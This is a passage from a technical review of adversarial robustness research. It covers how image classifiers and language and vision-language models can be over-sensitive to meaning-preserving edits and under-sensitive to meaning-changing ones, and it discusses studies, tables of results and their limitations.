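In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured the margin between images and the decision boundary in different directions. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that flips its predicted label, and restricted it to one set of directions at a time.

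Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues first trained a network with ten hidden layers on artificial data with 100 dimensions, of which one separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction, 12.4 when the attack could use all 99 others, and 102 when it could use only three random directions from those 99. The network had become sensitive to the informative direction and only slightly sensitive to the rest. It was not completely invariant to the noise, but they point out that a linear classifier fitted to the same data would show similar imperfections.

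For images, the researchers divided the possible changes by spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark (low) to fine detail (high). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. To find out whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The margins largely swapped too, so the pattern came from the data.

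On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the margins were moderate across the whole range. The researchers removed the high frequencies from the training images and trained another network, which became almost invariant to them and lost only about three percentage points of accuracy on the original test images. But a network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the images without high frequencies correctly. It had learned to depend on detail that it could have learned to do almost entirely without, much as the shiftMNIST networks depended on a pixel.

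A second artificial task shows that shifting the training points slightly can abruptly change which of two features a network uses. Along one direction, a small gap of adjustable size ε separates the classes. Along another, the classes alternate in bands 10 units apart. Either feature is enough for perfect accuracy. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the bands and was almost invariant along the direction with the gap. When ε was above 0.5, it used the gap and ignored the bands. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

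With ε just above 0.5, a small change can carry an input across the network's boundary, although the bands would allow a margin of about 5. The network also no longer responds to the bands at all, so if the oracle judged by them, the network would be both over-sensitive and under-sensitive on the same data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours regions in which straight lines can join images of the same class, which is impossible with alternating bands. They also cite concurrent work by Shah and colleagues, who used similar data to argue that a bias towards simple rules leads networks to use non-robust features.

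The same sensitivity to the position of training images may explain why adversarial training has such large effects. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in training were concentrated in the low frequencies, but the margins grew most in the high ones. Changing a few images is enough to move the boundary locally. The team replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial copies, kept their original labels and trained the network a little more. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images, and accuracy stayed at 90%.

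This account covers both failures, and the evidence for it is unusually direct because the researchers changed the data and saw the decision boundary change with it. But it describes where networks are sensitive better than it explains why they rely on one sufficient feature rather than another. The researchers' conjecture about straight lines is based mainly on one artificial task.

### More features than dimensions

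The last account concerns how networks store features internally. Here a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the image, and not, as for Ilyas and colleagues, any function of the input. A layer with n units has room for n directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store more than n by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network reads the strength of feature j as

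aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

Few features are active on ordinary images, so the sum is small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading for j, although j hasn't changed. This is the same accumulation that makes linear scores fragile, with features in place of pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data leads the network to store more of them. Across 30 such networks, those with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per unit. In one pair of networks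 they examined closely, the adversarially trained one had about half as much interference on average.

These small networks reconstruct their input instead of classifying it, so the attacks raise the reconstruction error and change no label. To study a real classifier, ResNet18 on ImageNet, where nobody can measure superposition directly, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The approximation was better for networks with stronger adversarial training, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because a network that kept less information about the image might also be easier to approximate. They also found that, in the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images (351 against 126). Images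 altered by the one-step FGSM activated hardly any more than clean ones.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a task in which each input contains one group of numbers per class. The true class is the one whose group has the largest sum, so a computer can work it out for any input. A linear network compresses the input into m hidden units and then scores k classes. With m = k, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any of the sizes they tried. With fewer hidden units than classes, attacks succeeded, and did so more often as compression increased.

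The perturbations that PGD found also matched the direction calculated from the network's weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Close agreement is expected, because in a linear network this direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The comparison between m = k and m < k is stronger evidence. Both networks are linear and see the same kind of data, so neither linearity nor the data alone can explain the difference.

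Neither paper tests for under-sensitivity, but a small example shows that superposition can produce it too. Suppose a network stores four classes, A to D, in two units, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) respectively. Its score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. The scores for C and D are the same differences with the signs reversed. The true class is the one with the most evidence.

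| Evidence for A, B, C, D | Score for A | Score for B | Network's label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A | A |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.15, 0 | 0.35 | 0.4 | B | A |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A | B |

Adding a little evidence for C makes the network answer B, which is over-sensitivity. Adding equal evidence for B and D changes the true class to B, but the two additions cancel and all four scores stay the same, which is under-sensitivity. With four units, the network could give each class its own direction and would make neither mistake. If B and D rarely occur together in the data, few examples in a normal test set would reveal these mistakes.

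Evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. They used the overlap between the classes' directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the logits of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, so interference in the last layer can't be their main cause, though interference in earlier layers might be. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples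 but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, but they concede that they can't estimate its share in real networks.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

| Account | Over-sensitivity | Under-sensitivity | What should reduce the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Yes | Only if they outweigh visible features | Removing those features from the data |
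| Overly robust features | No | Yes | More varied training data |
| Cross-entropy | Not by itself | Yes | A loss that penalises unused class information |
| Learned geometry | Yes | Yes | Changing which features the data contain |
| Superposition | Yes | In principle, but untested | Wider layers or fewer stored features |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Many accurate rules may fit the data, cross-entropy doesn't determine which of them the network learns, and a narrow layer may distort whichever one it does learn. Experiments that changed one factor at a time also found an effect in each case. Ilyas and colleagues got robust networks from ordinary training by changing only the images, Jacobsen and colleagues reduced shortcut errors by changing only the loss, and Stevinson and colleagues eliminated adversarial examples in a toy task by widening one layer.

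Varying a network's width is the clearest way to test whether adversarial examples come mainly from fragile features in the data or from superposition. A wider network trained on the same photographs should be harder to attack if superposition is the main cause, but about as easy to attack if fragile features are, since those features are still there to learn. The test would need to hold accuracy constant and check that the wider network uses its extra dimensions, because weight decay can leave most of them unused.

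The experiment with mislabelled data can't show which account is right. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition predicts the same result, since an attack works by activating combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images. Transfer between networks is more informative. Fragile features are properties of the data, so attacks on them should work on any network that has learned the data well. Attacks that exploit interference should transfer only between networks that arrange their features alike. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, 98% of attacks transferred when strong correlations in the data forced all networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 5% when the inputs were independent and each network arranged its features differently. Photographs contain many correlations, so both accounts predict that attacks will transfer between networks trained on them. Testing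 transfer on a data set with fragile features but few correlations among its other features would distinguish the two accounts.

If the information argument is right, a better loss can reduce under-sensitivity without affecting resistance to small perturbations. The other explanations don't imply this. Jacobsen and colleagues did not attack their improved network with small perturbations, so it is unknown whether its resistance to them changed. If overly robust features are the cause, under-sensitivity should fall as training data become less tidy, whatever the loss. It did fall in the digit networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained on shifted and rotated copies, but those networks still missed more changes of class than an undefended network did.

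## Both failures in language and vision-language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a sentence can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image's pixels can. The number of replaced words is also a poor measure of the distance between two sentences. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is unsafe" differ in one word but have opposite meanings, while two sentences with the same meaning may share hardly any words. Researchers who study text therefore replace the bound ε with two lists of edits, those that should keep the meaning and those that should change it.

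### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, turned this idea into definitions. Let S(x) contain every sentence that results from replacing any number of words in x with synonyms, and let A(x) contain every sentence that results from replacing one word with an antonym. As before, f is the classifier and O is the oracle. For a sentence x that the classifier gets right,

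- x′ is a *fickle* adversarial example if it belongs to S(x), f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x).
- x′ is an *obstinate* adversarial example if it belongs to A(x), f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Fickle examples correspond to sensitivity-based adversarial examples, and obstinate examples correspond to invariance-based ones. For images, both definitions use the same norm bound, but for text, each requires its own set of perturbations.

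S(x) is usually too large to search completely. If every word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. The attack program therefore starts with the words that matter most to the model's prediction and replaces them one at a time.

Word lists also replace much of the oracle's work. The program finds synonyms by looking for words with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that a computer derives from how people use each word), and it takes antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Nobody has to label the results, which saves a lot of effort compared with images, but the lists are sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of "race", which "competition" can't replace in "the whole race of human kind". An antonym can also leave the right answer unchanged. Whether the weather is great or bad, "we should go out and have fun" still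 implies that we should do something outdoors.

Chen and colleagues briefly describe earlier tests for each fault. In 2018, Feng and colleagues used input reduction, which deletes words from a text one at a time. The remaining text looked meaningless to people, but the model still made its original prediction with high confidence. The oracle would give such a text the garbage label, so these examples resemble the noise-like metamers more than a 3 that has become a 5. Also in 2018, Niu and Bansal tested dialogue models for both faults, using antonyms and added negations to test for under-sensitivity. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues studied under-sensitivity in reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage. They altered the questions by replacing names and other words according to their part of speech.

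### Training against synonyms

Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore synonyms makes it more likely to ignore antonyms, as the experiments on digits would suggest. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, on two tasks. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the other task, it predicts whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

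BERT was both over-sensitive and under-sensitive to changes in one pair of questions. It correctly labelled the original questions, about the difference between analog and digital systems, as duplicates. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one question changed BERT's answer to "non-duplicate", with 92.3% confidence. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" instead left the answer as "duplicate" and raised BERT's confidence from 92.2% to 97.6%.

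The main defence they tested was SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training and gives the resulting model certified robustness to synonym changes. They also tested A2T, a conventional form of adversarial training. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of antonym attacks that succeeded, meaning that the model kept its answer. The second is the percentage of synonym attacks that changed it.

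| Training | BERT, inference | RoBERTa, inference | BERT, duplicates | RoBERTa, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 / 36.6 | 55.9 / 30.9 | 44.9 / 21.2 | 40.5 / 18.9 |
| A2T | 56.5 / 21.7 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 42.4 / 13.0 |
| SAFER | 63.3 / 10.6 | 67.2 / 10.0 | 50.1 / 4.8 | 46.1 / 4.9 |
| Balanced (triplet) | 34.3 / 25.7 | 33.0 / 27.5 | 16.2 / 15.7 | 13.0 / 16.9 |

After SAFER training, synonym attacks succeeded far less often than after ordinary training, but antonym attacks succeeded 5 to 11 percentage points more often. Accuracy on unaltered sentences hardly changed, so a normal test would not have revealed this weakness. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects.

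Chen and colleagues say both defences make models more vulnerable to antonyms, but their numbers support this only for SAFER. With A2T, the success rate of antonym attacks rose by one or two points for RoBERTa but fell for BERT, by one point on inference and nearly nine on duplicate questions. A2T also protected less well against synonyms than SAFER, so the trade-off may appear only when training enforces a lot of invariance. When they added or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, SAFER made models more vulnerable on duplicate questions but made no significant difference on inference.

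The antonym figures also depend on the word lists, since no panel confirmed that each edit changed the true label. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding sentence pairs originally labeled neutral or non-duplicate, because an antonym rarely changes those labels. In some of the remaining "successful" attacks, the model must still have been right to keep its answer. These cases affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between training methods.

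### Balanced adversarial training

Their remedy is to train on both kinds of edit at once. For every training sentence x, the program makes one copy with synonyms, x_s, and one with an antonym, x_a. It then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that depends on the distances d between the model's internal representations of these sentences. In the version that worked best, the penalty is proportional to

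max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

The penalty falls when the synonym copy moves towards the original and when the antonym copy moves away from it. The constant m, called the margin, sets how much further from the original the antonym copy should be than the synonym copy. Chen and colleagues used a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and found that a margin close to 1 worked best. With a margin of 1, if the synonym copy is at distance 0.1 and the antonym copy at 0.2, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9. At this margin, the penalty reaches zero only when the synonym copy is at distance 0 and the antonym copy is at distance 1.

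This is a direct attempt to repair distance-oracle misalignment. Before the change, both kinds of copy lay close to the original in the model's representations. Afterwards, the antonym copies were clearly separate.

Compared with ordinary training, the balanced method reduced both faults for both models on both tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. It gave much less protection against synonyms than SAFER did. The result is still better than Rauter and colleagues' result with digits, perhaps because a program can produce antonym examples for a whole training set, while people have to label altered digits.

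The success may not extend to other changes of meaning, because the antonyms in training and testing came from the same kind of list. A model could do well by learning that swapping a word for its antonym usually changes the label, without getting better at understanding sentences. The comparison with SAFER is also uneven, since SAFER ran for 15 passes through the data and the balanced method for two or three.

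### Arithmetic problems with new names

BERT and RoBERTa choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas large language models write free-form answers and people use them for a much wider range of tasks. Most tests of these models make a small edit to a published problem and check the new answer, without searching for the worst edit.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used 677 primary-school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. They changed the characters' names in 341 problems and the number format in the other 336, for example by writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Neither edit changes the correct answer. They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the edited one.

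| Model | All edits | New names | New number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The percentages include problems that the model got wrong in the first place, so the flip rate among problems it initially got right was even higher. But Han and colleagues did not count problems that went from wrong to right. A model that can only just solve a problem may get it right or wrong depending on small details of wording, so some of the flips may come from instability that also turns wrong answers right.

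The figure of 63.1% is surprisingly high. It implies that Mistral-7B solved at least 63.1% of the problems in that group as originally written and at most 36.9% after a change such as "60%" to "60 percent". Automated grading could account for some of this drop, if a model that reads "5 dollars" is more likely to include a unit in its answer and the grading program doesn't accept it. This objection applies less to the results for new names.

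Han and colleagues also applied the models' final output step to the activations of every layer, a technique called the logit lens, which gives a provisional prediction at each depth. For problems that flipped, the predictions for the original and edited versions separated at an earlier layer than for problems that stayed correct. In Mistral-7B, the difference between the two predictions was about 1.7 times as large for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. The layers of an image network can enlarge a small change in a similar way, although here the starting change is a whole word.

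In a test on 60 flipped problems per model, they copied activations from the original problem into the edited version, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer at one or more layers for 43 of the 60 problems with Llama-3-8B, but for only three with Mistral-7B and none with Qwen2.5-7B. The same fault thus seems to have a different internal form in each model. Repairs based on this analysis corrected at most 12.2% of the flips.

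In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including several much larger ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another language model rewrote the questions using either synonyms or a different sentence structure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average and new sentence structures by 1.64.

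However, some of the synonyms damaged the questions. In an item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer is "hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, but it was rewritten as "ladder of necessities". Another option, "expectancy-value", became "anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theories by name might also hesitate, so a lower score on such items is not clear evidence of over-sensitivity. In a reading test where the program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, synonyms reduced exact matches by only about four points on average.

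Larger models were not consistently more robust. But a drop in score is a poor way to compare models, because one that can't do the task already scores too low to drop much. The smallest model Kostić and colleagues tested scored 13.3% on the original MMLU questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, and its score rose slightly after the edits.

### A gradient for prompts

The words in a prompt are discrete, but the activations a language model computes from them are continuous, so calculus applies to the activations. Liu and Chu (2026) used this continuity in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* to adapt the gradient argument from images to language models.

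Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce activations h₀ and h₁ at some layer, and π(y | h) is the probability that the model then gives to the right next token y. For small differences, the change in log-probability is roughly the gradient multiplied by the difference in activations. It therefore can't exceed about

‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Liu and Chu computed both factors for models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 phrasings of the same multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the activations of two equivalent prompts rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to keep the product of the two factors small. They concluded that language models separate equivalent prompts, whereas image classifiers cluster images of the same class.

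The comparison with image classifiers is weaker than it looks. For the image network, Liu and Chu scaled all activations to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. They evidently did not do this for the language models, because the distance reached 70. Activations may become larger from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between the two prompts' activations even if the angle between them stayed the same.

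As with the limits for AlexNet's layers, a large upper limit doesn't prove that the output changes much. If the difference between two prompts is perpendicular to the gradient, the probability stays nearly the same however large the limit is. The formula also assumes that the difference is small, and 70 may be far too large.

Liu and Chu's other results give the account some support. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When they forced the difference in activations to zero at one layer, the models' sensitivity fell, as one would expect when later layers receive nearly the same input. Of three kinds of edit to one set of prompts, typing errors moved the activations furthest, followed by misplaced spaces and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Misspelling a word can split it into quite different tokens,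 so an error that a person barely notices may change the model's input a lot.

### Changed problems with familiar answers

Tests for under-sensitivity use the opposite kind of edit. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and tested six models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They made three kinds of edit, in up to ten cumulative steps:

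- deleting a tenth of the words at each step
- replacing an ordinary word with an obscure technical one
- replacing a single word so that the task changes, such as "max" with "min".

Ismailov and Asanova tested three kinds of edits to programming problems, running all 11,853 programs the models wrote on the tests for the original problems. The models still passed in about 85% of cases when words were missing, and in 56% of cases with obscure terms. When an edit changed the task, such as by replacing "max" with "min", they passed in 46% of cases, which suggests that they had solved the old problem. Ismailov and Asanova describe the models as having adapted in the other 54%.

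The models failed 8–15% of the problems even before any edit. If they also failed these problems afterwards, then they responded to the edit in only 46–50% of the problems they could originally solve, and even in those cases, a program that fails the old tests may not solve the new problem. The pass rate also fell as edits accumulated, so the response to a single changed word must have been weaker than the average suggests.

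Other errors are failures to adapt to an edit that was meant to change the correct program. A language model chose the edits, and nobody wrote new tests to confirm that each one did so. In one problem, the task is to count the space-separated segments of a text. When "non-space characters" became "non-space phonemes", the models kept splitting the text at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt, but a sensible programmer would probably do the same.

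In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked their edits more carefully. They had 17 people collect simple puzzles and arithmetic problems, mostly at primary-school level, and change a condition in each so that it needed a different solution. Moderators then checked that every new problem had one reasonable answer. The result, RoR-Bench, contains 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the task is to find when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

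On average, the models scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and OpenAI's o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. Both models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but on the altered problems they had little or no advantage over the best models that don't. o1 had the highest score on these problems, but it was only three points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without long reasoning (26.8%), which did better than DeepSeek-R1. The models did worst on 32 altered problems that had no solution. None of the nine models whose scores Yan and colleagues highlight recognised more than 14% of them as unsolvable.

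A lower score shows under-sensitivity only if the model gives the answer to the original problem, and the score doesn't distinguish that answer from other mistakes. Yan and colleagues also chose original problems that good models could solve, so scores were likely to fall somewhat on any new set. But the altered problems are generally no harder than the originals, and this selection alone can't easily explain a fall of 50 or 60 points.

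### Memory, graders and typing errors

One explanation is that the models remember these problems. LeetCode tasks and classic puzzles appear all over the internet, often with solutions. Ismailov and Asanova tested this by hiding the name of the function the model had to complete, since that name usually describes the original task. With the name hidden, the pass rate after a change of task dropped from 46% to 34%. The models abandoned the old solution more often, evidently because the name had helped them recall it. Other traces of the original problem remained, so this doesn't show how well the models would do on a problem they had never seen.

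The function name also makes the right answer less clear. If a function has "max" in its name and one word of the description has changed to "min", a human programmer might reasonably think the description is wrong. The car problem is also unclear, since "when will they meet?" is an odd question about cars driving apart. A model that treats the edit as a typing error may be answering what the user meant, in which case its fault is not mentioning the discrepancy.

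Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the wording literally. The average gap shrank only from 52 to 47 points. For o1, the score on altered problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, so treating the alterations as typing errors accounts for some of its failures but not most of them. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, and models often became too strict about wording, for example questioning what "fair" means in a question about a fair game. Showing a model five other altered problems with solutions raised scores by about ten points on average.

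An explicit instruction may not be enough, because models can override it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, give an example in which the prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another example, the prompt described rabbits as permanently infertile, but the model changed this to "temporarily infertile" in its reasoning, which turned the task into the familiar Fibonacci problem.

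Jang and colleagues built a set of 164 altered mathematics problems and puzzles to separate models that miss a condition from those that notice it and then ignore it. Another language model judged from the beginning of each chain of reasoning whether the new condition had been noticed. On altered competition problems, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, noticed it in 82% of cases, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning. But when the models had noticed the condition, QwQ-32B was right 49% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 59%. If real, this difference would mean that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to return to a familiar solution. However, it could easily be chance, because there were only 34 of these problems and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about seven points.

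Automated grading adds some uncertainty to all these results. GPT-4o graded the answers in RoR-Bench and was also one of the models that did badly on the altered problems. It could have wrongly accepted or rejected some answers, but it would have to make a very large number of mistakes to produce a gap of 50 points.

These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, most of which have since been replaced, so they are not estimates of how often current models fail. Rerunning the same tests would only partly show that, because both sets of altered problems have been public since 2025 and newer models may have seen them in training. A fair test would need new edits to familiar problems, answers checked by people, and a separate count of replies that repeat the solution to the original problem.

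### Blurring the part of the picture that matters

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns an image into activations, and a language model uses these and a question about the image to write an answer. The combined model can fail because the encoder loses the relevant detail or because the language model doesn't use it.

RoR-Bench includes 57 pairs of image problems in which a familiar picture can mislead these models. Many use well-known optical illusions. In one pair, the original question is whether a stack of shaded diamonds appears to get darker from top to bottom, which it does as a whole. The altered question is about each diamond separately, and the answer is no. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91% on the original questions to 18% on the altered ones. Yan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were especially likely to identify a picture's origin, which helped them on the original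 questions but hurt them on the altered ones.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured directly how much answers depend on the relevant part of an image. The study covers six models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and three sets of questions about what a picture shows. For each question, the method has four steps:

1. Pick out the main noun phrase in the question, such as "the red cup".
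2. Use an object detector and a segmentation program to find the matching region of the image.
3. Blur that region strongly. If the detector finds no clear match, blur the whole image.
4. Compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / p_blur(t) ),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens t. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Zhang counts a case as insensitive if the value is below 0.05. For a question with two possible answers, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 99% to 95% gives about 0.02 and counts as insensitive, while a fall from 90% to 70% gives about 0.12 and does not.

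Between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive, depending on the model and the set of questions. When Zhang blurred the whole image for 200 questions, 6% of cases with Qwen3-VL-8B were insensitive, compared with 41.5% when the blur covered only the relevant region. So the models use the image, but often not the part the question seems to be about. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

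To find out where the information gets lost, Zhang took 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive. For each of the six models, Zhang used a simple linear classifier to predict from the vision encoder's activations whether the image was blurred. The classifiers were right 72–79% of the time, but the most likely answer token changed in only 2–11% of the cases. Zhang concludes that the encoders represent the change but the language models don't carry it through to the answer.

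The evidence for this is real but limited. The linear classifier would be right half the time by guessing, so the difference between 72% and 11% overstates the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were also bound to be stable, because Zhang selected cases where they were. The results from the other five models are more informative, although their insensitivity is correlated with Qwen3-VL-8B's. Recognising blur is also easier than recognising what it hides, so an encoder could register that a patch has lost its sharp edges without representing whether it contains a cup.

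It is also unclear whether the answer should have changed. Blurring removes evidence, whereas an invariance-based example needs an image for which the correct answer is different. If a cup is still visible as a red shape, or the saucer and spoon around it make its presence obvious, "yes" remains correct. Zhang did not ask people to answer the questions from the blurred images. The error rates suggest that insensitivity is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. On questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong in 10.5% of its least sensitive cases and in none of its most sensitive ones. On questions about basic visual details, it was wrong in 15% of its least sensitive cases and 25% of its most sensitive ones. The 40–97% range is therefore an upper limit on how often these models ignore something they need, and the true rate could be far lower.

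Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, looked for the smallest distortion that a model can detect when it compares two pictures. In a pilot experiment, they changed the contrast of 50 photographs in small steps and tested 16 open models. Three gave the same response at every level, although people saw a difference after one to four steps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B varied its response in 75% of cases in the lowest range, where people noticed nothing. Missing a contrast change is a fault when comparing two pictures, but not when naming an object.

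### What carries over from image classifiers

The definitions of over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity also apply to language and vision-language models, because they depend on an oracle and a set of allowed changes rather than on pixels. The problem of misalignment also remains, since a paraphrase can change more words than an edit that reverses the meaning.

Most of the geometry does not carry over to text. A program can compute the gradient of a language model's output with respect to its input embeddings, but a small step along that gradient usually ends at a point that matches no text. For the same reason, an algorithm like Level Set Traversal has no continuous path of sentences to follow from one meaning to another, and there is no smooth boundary between sentences with a curvature to measure. The geometry still applies to a model's activations, as in the work of Liu and Chu, and to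 the image that a vision-language model receives.

The argument that many tiny changes add up also matters less for text. An attacker can alter 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph but only a few dozen words in a typical question. Yet language models proved over-sensitive to edits that nobody had chosen to fool them, such as renaming a character, while faint random noise rarely has this effect on an image classifier. This is partly because replacing a word is never a tiny change to the model's input, even when it makes no difference to the reader.

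As in shortcut learning, the function name in a LeetCode problem is like the extra pixel in shiftMNIST, because either one identifies the familiar answer without the rest of the input. Jacobsen and colleagues only removed the pixel, whereas Ismailov and Asanova both removed the name and tested directly for under-sensitivity by keeping the name and changing the task.

Reducing one fault may increase the other in language models, but this is less certain than it is for digit classifiers. The clearest evidence comes from one training method applied to BERT and RoBERTa. The studies of larger models tested finished systems without training them against either fault. Comparing reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts gives only indirect evidence, because their training differs in many ways. An experiment could settle the question by training copies of one large model on different mixtures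 of harmless and meaningful edits, then testing each copy on kinds of edits it had not seen.
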